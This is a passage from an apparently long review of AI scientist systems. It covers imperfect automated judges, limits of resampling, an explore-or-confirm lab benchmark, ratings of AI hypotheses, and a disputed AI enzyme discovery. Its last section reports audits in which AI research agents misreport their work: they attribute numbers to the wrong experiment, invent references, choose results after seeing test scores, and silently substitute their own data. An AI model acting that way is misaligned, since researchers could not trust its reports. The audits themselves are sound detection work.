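Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Accepting answers by majority vote can therefore let through a larger share of wrong answers than using a single judge. Suppose one judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, while a panel's majority accepts 90 and 40 percent. If half of all answers are right, 73 percent of the answers the single judge accepts are right, compared with 69 percent for the panel. The panel accepts more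 right answers, but its acceptance rate for wrong answers rises by a larger factor. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Why more attempts stop helping

A system can also make many attempts at one problem and submit one that passes. With a perfect checker, the chance of success keeps rising with the number of attempts, as in the earlier formula. With an imperfect checker, the system may submit a false pass instead. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts, when the system picks at random among those that pass:

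S = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. The second factor approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, so success levels off at a ÷ s, the share of passes that are true. With the first set of numbers above, the limit is 15 percent:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted answer is correct |
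|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% |
| 500 | 99% | 15.4% |

After 500 attempts the system has almost certainly found a correct answer, but it usually submits a wrong one. Going from 50 attempts to 500 raises its chance of submitting a correct answer by less than one percentage point. Reducing the share of wrong answers that pass the check from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise the upper limit on that chance to about 65 percent.

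The same gap appears on real problems. Iyengar analysed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to 98 percent of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43 percent. Other models often don't close this gap, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Llama's success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.80 with Gemma-7B's.

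*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured false passes in programming by checking programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had more false passes. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts, checked by the standard tests, would still do worse than a strong model with one attempt.

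Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a developer should allow if wrong programs cause harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero when a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. They treat proof checkers as an exception, because a system that never passes wrong answers can keep trying.

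Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked directly whether late passes are less trustworthy. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and had people re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions:

| Attempts needed | False passes according to people | False passes according to a 72-billion-parameter model |
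|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 12.6% |

Many of the false passes were lucky guesses that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Qwen2.5, the second judge, also found more false passes among late successes, but it missed most of the ones people found. A developer who checks a system's results with another language model could therefore badly underestimate how many are wrong.

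The right number of attempts depends on the model, the checker and the budget, so these results don't mean that a system should stop at a few. Developers can estimate the number from a small sample of problems with known answers. Iyengar fitted the formula to such samples and used it to divide computing between attempts and checks. On new problems, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Strong search also finds faults in the scorer. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) document this pattern across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, but they argue that rigorous checks can turn the same inventiveness toward discovery.

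### Explore or re-test

When readings are noisy, a laboratory has to divide its limited measurements between confirming promising candidates and testing new ones. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how language models handle this choice. They built Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign in which the researchers know every candidate's true value but the model doesn't.

Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, like the amino acids at four positions in a protein, so there are 160,000 candidates. Karim and Keon used three "landscapes", tables that give each candidate a value. They generated one and took the other two from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the names of the amino acids so that a model couldn't recall the best variants from its training data. On every landscape, the best candidate has a value of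 8.76, and only the top 7 percent of candidates are viable, meaning they work well enough to measure.

A campaign runs as follows:

1. The model receives one viable candidate and its value. On the generated landscape, this is 6.87.
2. In each of 15 rounds, it orders four measurements, for a total of 60. It can order new candidates or repeat earlier ones.
3. The simulator rejects candidates that aren't viable and asks for replacements. After three rejected replacements in a row, that measurement is lost.
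4. About 15 percent of orders for viable candidates fail at random and return nothing.
5. Every other order returns the true value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 7.3 percent of that value.
6. After the last round, the model picks one candidate, and its true value is the score.

Readings of a candidate worth 8.0 have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a candidate worth 7.5 can easily get a higher reading. Averaging four readings of the same candidate halves the noise, but uses three extra measurements that could have tested new candidates.

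Karim and Keon divide the distance between the final pick and the best possible candidate into two parts:

exploration loss = best value in the landscape − best value among the candidates measured

selection loss = best value among the candidates measured − value of the final pick

Suppose the best candidate of all is worth 8.8, the best one that a model measured is worth 8.0, and the model picks one worth 7.7. The exploration loss is 0.8 and the selection loss is 0.3. Trying too few candidates tends to raise the exploration loss, and relying on single lucky readings tends to raise the selection loss.

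For comparison, Karim and Keon wrote simple programs that follow fixed rules. The "guessing rule" re-tests its current best candidate a set number of times per round and otherwise tries candidates that differ from it by one letter. On the generated landscape, it re-tests once per round. The table gives the average results there:

| | Measurements spent on re-tests | Value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
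|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

All five models did worse than the guessing rule, for different reasons. The first three kept re-testing the same few candidates. They chose well among those they had measured, but few of those were good. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but often chose the wrong candidate. In 78 percent of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once.

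The differences in final value are modest, and the guessing rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after the runs, picking the one that worked best on each landscape. A version that never re-tested would have scored 7.71, about the same as the models. Another program, which ranks untried candidates using its own earlier readings, scored 7.93 and depended less on the number of re-tests chosen. The models could therefore have done better with the information they had.

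### When re-testing is worthwhile

The two protein landscapes gave a more mixed picture:

| | Re-tests on GB1 | Final pick on GB1 | Re-tests on PhoQ | Final pick on PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
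| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the guessing rule on both proteins, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher on PhoQ. Sol's lead is uncertain, partly because it picked the same candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns. When Karim and Keon ran the guessing rule under the same random conditions as each model, Opus, Flash and Sol scored about the same as the rule on PhoQ, while DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower.

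Re-testing hardly helped on the proteins because their best candidates differ a lot in value, so one noisy reading rarely puts them in the wrong order. The ten best candidates span about a third of a standard deviation of the noise on the generated landscape, about three standard deviations on GB1, and almost seven on PhoQ. Re-testing would begin to help only if the noise were about four times as large on PhoQ and about eight times as large on GB1. A fixed instruction such as "measure everything three times" would therefore waste most of the budget on one protein but might make sense in a noisier experiment.

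### What changed the models' choices

Karim and Keon tried three kinds of help for the models that re-tested too much. A summary of all readings so far and an explanation of how the landscape was built each changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points. The third was a list of ten untried candidates that each differed by one letter from one of the model's three best, ranked by a simple formula fitted to the model's own readings. It reduced re-testing by 18 points for Opus, 26 for Flash and 31 for DeepSeek.

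The list had its largest effect on GB1, where it improved the final picks of Flash and DeepSeek by more than three units. Without it, they had tried on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. On the generated landscape, the benefit mostly disappeared. Flash's best measured candidate improved by 0.17, for example, but its selection loss rose by 0.13 because it had more candidates to choose from and fewer readings of each. The list didn't noticeably change the final picks of Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tried many candidates.

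The three models apparently re-tested so much because they had run out of new candidates to suggest. Noise explains only part of the re-testing. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the models, the models still used about half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats, which could provide no new information. In a separate one-round test, telling the models that readings were exact made no detectable difference.

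Raising the temperature had little effect on how often the models re-tested or on the value of their final picks. Karim and Keon ran the main study at temperature 0 and repeated part of it at temperature 1 with the three models that re-tested most. The share of re-tests fell by 0.3 percentage points for Opus, 1.0 for DeepSeek and 5.5 for Flash, which still spent 90 percent of its measurements on re-tests. The value of the final picks changed by at most 0.07, too little to distinguish from chance.

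More reasoning increased exploration but made the results worse. With reasoning switched on, Opus and Flash devoted 7.5 to 12.4 percentage points less to re-tests and tried about four to seven more candidates per campaign. The value of their final picks fell by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because even the best candidates they measured were worse than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes produced more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round, yet its final pick was still usually a candidate it had measured only once.

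Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's campaigns and replaced the last round with re-tests of its top three candidates, which recovered only about 23 percent of its selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, and four measurements could cover only a few. Re-testing promising candidates throughout the campaign would probably work better.

Training may also help. Karim and Keon trained a small program on other generated landscapes, and it picked better candidates on the main generated landscape than all five language models did, under the same conditions as the models' campaigns. It used about 10 percent of its measurements on repeats, mostly to retry orders that had failed. But it did worse than Sol on GB1, so what it learned didn't carry over completely.

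Wellocate leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Testing a new candidate takes no more resources than repeating a test, whereas a real laboratory first has to make the new molecule. The simulator usually catches candidates that aren't viable before they use up a measurement. Its readings don't drift over time, so there is no benefit from repeats that would reveal a faulty instrument in a real laboratory. A model that re-tests too much in Wellocate therefore wouldn't necessarily re-test too much in a laboratory. The agents also had no tools and no memory except the record of earlier orders in each prompt. An AI scientist system with a planning program might divide its measurements differently.

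### Does the evidence support the next experiment?

Wellocate evaluates a whole campaign, but a developer may also want to know whether each experiment was a reasonable choice at the time. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) offers a way to check this. Suppose cells treated with the blood-pressure drug produce less scar tissue. The drug may be blocking the protein, or it may be killing the cells. Counting the living cells can help separate these explanations, but measuring the scar tissue again can't, because scar tissue would decrease either way.

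ProbeAudit gives each possible experiment a score for how strongly the explanations disagree about its result:

V = Σ p × (m − m̄)²

Here p is the current probability of an explanation, m is the result it predicts, and m̄ is the average prediction, weighted by those probabilities. If the two explanations are equally likely, and they predict that 95 and 60 percent of the cells will survive, counting cells scores 0.031. If they also predict that scar tissue will fall to 40 and 42 percent of its normal level, measuring scar tissue again scores 0.0001.

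In practice the predictions often come from a few pilot runs, so an experiment can look informative by chance. ProbeAudit therefore calculates a range for each score and gives the chosen experiment one of three labels. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the labels mean:

- Supported: the low end of its range is above 90 percent of the high end for every alternative.
- Contradicted: the high end of its range is below 90 percent of the low end for some alternative.
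- Unresolved: the pilot runs can't settle the question.

If the chosen experiment scores between 0.025 and 0.036, the choice is supported as long as no alternative can score above 0.020. If an alternative could score as high as 0.030, the choice is unresolved, though it may still be the best one.

Guo tested ProbeAudit on machine learning programs with planted faults, such as wrong labels or missing data. Each experiment retrained a program with one thing changed and measured its error. ProbeAudit used an average of 32 pilot runs for each combination of fault and experiment. It could certify a choice as supported in 38.1 percent of 1,920 decisions when it spread the runs evenly, and in 48.1 percent when it concentrated the same number of runs on the leading experiment and its closest rival. Comparisons with separate runs found no certified choice that missed the tolerance. The certification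 rate ranged from 1 in 240 decisions on one dataset to 239 in 240 on another.

A developer who blocked every experiment that ProbeAudit left unresolved would block many good ones. In the same test, the experiments with the highest estimated scores fell short of the best by less than 1 percent on average, yet ProbeAudit could certify fewer than half of them. The method also missed many bad choices. In another test, a program deliberately chose the experiment with the lowest estimated score 960 times, and a more sensitive version of the audit contradicted only 121 of those choices.

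On four of the datasets, choosing experiments by this score identified the planted fault 94.5 percent of the time after an average of 2.6 experiments, compared with 91.1 percent after 3.9 experiments chosen at random. But a high score doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis. On one dataset with very uneven noise, using the score led to the right fault 84 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a rule based on expected information. If conditions change after the pilot runs, ProbeAudit can also certify a choice using measurements that no longer apply.

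Guo tested ProbeAudit only on programs with fixed rules, so it hasn't yet measured how often language models choose experiments that their evidence supports. ProbeAudit also needs a list of possible explanations in advance. If the blood-pressure drug reduces scarring in a third way that isn't on the list, the audit can approve an experiment that doesn't help find the cause.

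## How scientists and experiments judge unusual ideas from AI

Most laboratories can't test every idea, so scientists usually judge a proposal by reading it first. These assessments suggest that language models' ideas are more often too conventional than too unusual. The models rarely predict that an expected effect is absent, and some of their ideas that looked new closely matched published papers. Scientists also prefer to pursue ideas they already consider probable. Laboratory tests have confirmed a number of AI proposals, but many of these were new uses for existing drugs.

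### A survey of preprint authors

In the largest study so far, scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started from 121,640 preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The study ran as follows:

1. OpenAI's model o3-mini extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background to it and the authors' own hypotheses.
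2. A filter discarded puzzles and backgrounds whose sentences came too close to those hypotheses.
3. Each of 26 models read the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. The researchers sent each author five clearly different AI hypotheses for the paper.
5. The authors passed a comprehension test and then rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

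The researchers left out the preprint server whose papers are most common in training data, because a model might simply remember the answer.

Only 6,749 scientists took part, about one for every 18 preprints. After careless responses were removed, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. Bao and colleagues found no systematic difference between respondents and non-respondents in any characteristic they could observe, and weighting the answers to correct for non-response changed little. But people who answer an email about AI hypotheses may be unusually keen on AI or unusually annoyed by it, and publication records wouldn't show that.

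The models were most conventional in avoiding null hypotheses, which predict no effect. "The blood-pressure drug does not affect the scarring protein" would be an informative null hypothesis if most researchers expected an effect. The human authors proposed such hypotheses in just 0.8 percent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving models more background or access to the web didn't close the gap.

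Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned to propose few null hypotheses from the scientific literature, where null results are scarce. Post-training is a less likely cause, since models without it did not consistently propose more of them. The authors may also have had an advantage from seeing preliminary results that pointed to no effect.

The nineteen models that answered without reasoning first produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper, which fits the narrowing that post-training can cause. The seven reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses, about as diverse as those of the human authors. This comparison used embeddings, so it partly reflects wording, and it doesn't measure whether the additional ideas were any good.

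### What made scientists willing to pursue an idea

The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more on how probable they rated it than on how feasible or novel they rated it. In Bao and colleagues' statistical model, probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, perhaps because failed experiments cost so much there.

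Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and this was the strongest single predictor of their willingness. They rated such hypotheses as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. This preference may partly be a bias toward the familiar, but it may also be good judgment, since the scientists had already studied their own hypotheses and often knew the results. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them as worse.

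These preferences could make an AI scientist system more conventional than its model. If the research assistant lists 20 ideas for treating liver scarring and the scientist picks the three most probable, the blood-pressure drug will probably never be tested in the laboratory, even if the model explored freely.

Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the ratings can't show which are true. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so their answers may partly reflect how they feel about AI. The models were general-purpose and answered only once, and a system such as Co-Scientist, which criticises and revises its hypotheses over many rounds, might do better.

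### Automated judges as a substitute

Many AI scientist systems use a language model to rank ideas, so it matters whether such judges agree with experts. Bao and colleagues gave three such judges the same instructions they gave scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' for any quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores had little effect.

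The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. It is unclear how much of this gap is bias, because the scientists in the survey rated only the AI hypotheses.

Searching the literature doesn't necessarily make a judge better at rating novelty. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes a tool that compares each idea with related papers. The tool's novelty scores correlated with expert ratings of 93 ideas at 0.384, and GPT-5 Mini's at 0.385.

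Training on expert ratings helped more. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69 percent of the time for novelty and 67 percent for probability. Reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other on 61 percent of similar comparisons, but they were judging whole papers from many authors, so the comparison is rough. A developer who used such a model to reward probable ideas would also pass the scientists' caution on to the system.

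### Human and AI ideas, before and after the work

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared 49 research proposals by people with 49 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven topics in language model prompting. The study involved 104 researchers. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't easily guess the source. Reviewers gave the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference in feasibility was not statistically significant.

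To produce the AI proposals, the model first wrote about 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Removing near-duplicates left only about 5 percent of them, and a ranking program then chose the most promising. The human participants each wrote one proposal, often with an idea they had thought of for the study.

Reviewers disagreed a lot about novelty. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 228 ratings of 98 of these ideas, most of which had only two ratings. It split the ratings of each idea into two halves at random, many times over, and found an average correlation of 0.262 between the halves. A standard formula estimates how reliable the full set of ratings would be:

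adjusted correlation = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.262, this gives a reliability of 0.415, with a plausible range of 0.113 to 0.605. The average over 49 ideas can still be informative, because random disagreements partly cancel out. But if a developer picks a single proposal for its high novelty score, that score may be high by chance. The noise also limits how well any automated judge can appear to do. By the usual theory of measurement, even a judge that measured each idea's true novelty perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.415) with such ratings.

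In 2025, a follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas were still good once researchers carried them out. The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a proposal. AI had produced 24 of the proposals and people had produced 19. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

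Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Forty-three projects are too few to establish that the human ideas were better, but the results do undermine the claim that the AI ideas were better.

The main reason seems to be that reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs, while reviewers of the proposals had to imagine whether the methods would work. Poor execution is a less convincing explanation, because the researchers mostly changed details such as datasets and measures and left the central idea alone. The way the AI ideas were selected may also have contributed, since a program that chooses among thousands of ideas by their text will tend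 to favour those that sound good, much as a protein search can find sequences that merely score well.

### Ideas that copied existing papers

Some AI ideas that look novel are close copies of published work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for papers that matched 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the overlap because the documents described the same methods in different words.

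Reviewers who only rate novelty may miss such copies unless they know the earlier paper or search for it. Copying could therefore explain part of the high novelty scores in the blind comparison, though the 24 percent figure comes from a different set of ideas and can't be applied directly to these.

Copying is a different failure from hallucination. If the research assistant proposes the blood-pressure drug because it learned of the idea from an obscure paper that already tested it, the idea may be correct, but the assistant would have discovered nothing, and the laboratory might pay to repeat an experiment. Making the model's statements more accurate wouldn't fix this, and neither would raising its temperature. The assistant would need to search earlier papers for the same method as well as for similar wording.

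### Aiming for ideas that people would miss

One way to avoid familiar ideas is to model which ideas researchers are likely to have. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who also worked on the survey of preprint authors, tried this in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They built a network that links researchers to the materials, drugs, diseases and properties in their papers. A program then took random walks through it, for example from a drug to a scientist who has studied it, then to a disease the same scientist has studied. When many such paths connect a drug and a disease, somebody is well placed to link the two.

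Accounting for scientists' expertise improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 percent compared with methods that used only the content of papers, so what scientists discover next apparently depends a good deal on who knows what.

Sourati and Evans then reversed the aim and looked for promising combinations that few researchers were in a position to notice. They called these "alien" hypotheses. To keep them plausible, they also measured how closely the literature associated a material with a property, using embeddings of the words in scientific abstracts. A material can score well on this measure if it appears in similar contexts to the property, even if no paper mentions both. In simplified form, each hypothesis gets the score

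score = (1 − β) × plausibility + β × distance from researchers

where β sets how strongly to avoid the crowd. Here are three invented candidates for treating liver scarring:

| Candidate | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative of a known drug | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Blood-pressure drug | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
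| Randomly chosen chemical | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

The familiar drug ranks first at β = 0 and the blood-pressure drug at β = 0.4. At β = 0.9, the random chemical ranks first because plausibility hardly counts.

Sourati and Evans checked the results against theoretical estimates, such as calculations of how well a material should turn heat into electricity. As they increased the weight on distance from researchers, the suggested combinations soon stopped appearing in scientists' later papers, while the theoretical scores held up for longer. Settings in the middle range therefore produced hypotheses that people were unlikely to reach but that still looked promising. The estimates are no substitute for experiments, and a hypothesis may be far from researchers because experts have good unpublished reasons to ignore it.

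*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applies a similar principle to research directions, looking for coherent ones that researchers would be unlikely to think of. Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated four ideas, one from each of four methods, without knowing which method had produced them. Each idea received about one rating. Given how much reviewers disagreed in the 2024 experiment, a survey this small could detect only large differences between the methods.

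### How many attempts a laboratory success takes

Experiments can settle questions that ratings can't, at least for the ideas somebody chooses to test. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers used Co-Scientist in 2025 to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, the disease in the running example. They tested the drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional tissue models grown from human cells. Two of the three recommended drugs that affect gene regulation significantly reduced scarring.

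Co-Scientist's results on leukaemia were more uneven. According to Thakur, the compound it proposed, KIRA6, was most active against one line of cancer cells and less active against two others. Another system, Robin, used laboratory results to choose its next step in a study of an eye disease that damages central vision. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and then identified two more drug candidates.

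Designing new molecules also works more often than it used to. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the individual designs bound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the designs, and that Anthropic considers a success rate of 10 to 15 percent typical for the field.

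The table puts these figures beside earlier ones:

| Project | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's drugs for liver scarring | 3 drugs | 2 reduced scarring in organoids | 1.5 |
| Claude's protein binders | Designs for 15 targets | 22 to 35% bound | About 3 to 5 |
| Antibiotics from Collins's lab | 24 compounds | 7 killed bacteria or stopped their growth | 3.4 |
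| Hallucinated proteins from Baker's lab | 129 designs | 27 had the expected type of fold | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's mathematics collection | About 4,000 problems | 372 results | 11 |

The last column depends on what counts as an attempt. Collins's lab designed more than 36 million compounds and chose 24 of them, so it generated about five million designs for every success. Success also means something different in each row, and none of these laboratory results shows that a treatment helps patients.

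A high success rate isn't always a good sign, either. A laboratory that tested only close relatives of known drugs would succeed often but find few surprises. The three drugs for liver scarring already existed, and chemists knew roughly what they did.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

The enzyme pattern that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 is a clearer case of an AI system detecting something unexpected. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the enzyme system as "autonomously discovered", with only high-level direction from scientists.

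In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used a language model to see whether it could notice oddities in DNA while reading billions of sequences. Ordinary software searches DNA databases for features that people have defined in advance, so it can overlook anything else that is strange. A human expert might notice an oddity but can't read that many sequences.

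They asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions. The "950 agents" are therefore closer to 950 pieces of work than to independent researchers. In each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. From a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people.

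The announced finding came from one agent's departure from its main task. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting it to people, the agent counted the repeats, looked for similar arrangements in known systems and checked published research. It didn't have to make anything up to explore the anomaly.

Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and found that the viruses carrying the pattern turn the repeats into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, so the system's function remains unknown. The comparison with CRISPR is about the layout of the DNA and doesn't mean that anyone can use the system to edit genes.

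### Who made the discovery?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the pattern first. He had worked on the system for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that his description was in unpublished doctoral work. Mestre had often used Claude in his research and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies this and that Mestre has stopped using Claude.

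If the agents found the pattern independently, Mestre's work suggests they had recognised something a specialist also thought worth studying, although they weren't the first. If his conversations had somehow reached the model, the finding would be another case of unrecognised copying. The agent's literature search couldn't have shown which had happened, because a search of published papers won't turn up an unpublished thesis.

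Biologists also disagree about how much the finding is worth. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026). The critics who called finding such clusters the easy part think the real discovery lies in working out what the genes do. Feng Zhang's praise is compatible with that objection, since AI agents can contribute to a discovery by doing the easy part.

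Some of the dispute is about whether an AI can be a discoverer. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge. They reject the view that a discoverer must have certain mental capacities, such as understanding and an awareness of its own reasoning. On that view, AI systems that lack these capacities can't discover anything, however useful their output. By Duede and Friedman's standard, Claude could deserve credit for noticing the repeats, if it did so independently, and the scientists for showing that the virus uses them to make RNA, but nobody could yet claim to have discovered what the system does.

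## Keeping guesses from being reported as findings

An AI scientist system can propose unlikely ideas without misleading anyone, as long as its report keeps those ideas separate from its results. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that many systems failed to do this. These systems attached numbers to the wrong experiment, cited papers that don't exist, picked their best result after seeing the scores, or replaced the data they were given with data of their own. Developers can prevent much of this by changing how a system writes and checks its reports, without limiting the ideas it may propose.

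### Wrong numbers and results picked afterwards

Most of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* failed its integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. The newest models did better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none of the other six agents' papers did. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, which might have favoured OpenAI's models. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers. Claude ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate.

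For *Beyond fabrication*, annotators tried to trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The research assistant would make this mistake if it wrote that the blood-pressure drug cut the protein's activity by 60 percent, when that figure came from its test of a known blocker. The claim would be a hallucination even though the number is real, because nothing supports what it says about the drug.

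Systems also choose which results to report after seeing them. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70 percent and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 runs will score about 73.7 percent, so a paper that reports only that run shows an improvement that doesn't exist.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two systems use test scores to choose among experiments. Machine learning researchers keep a test set, which they should use only once, for the final evaluation. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their performance on the other data, and asked it to choose the best. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 82 percent of trials and never picked the bottom one. When the researchers reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, it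 picked the bottom candidate in 49 percent of trials. For Agent Laboratory, the other system, that share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the test labels wrong, so a legitimate method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of 20 runs, though it had not trained on the test data. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

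In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI systems on computer engineering problems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud providers. ScientistOne is also the name of their own system, built at Google.

| System | Reported scores that reproduced | Invented references | Papers whose described method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
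| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
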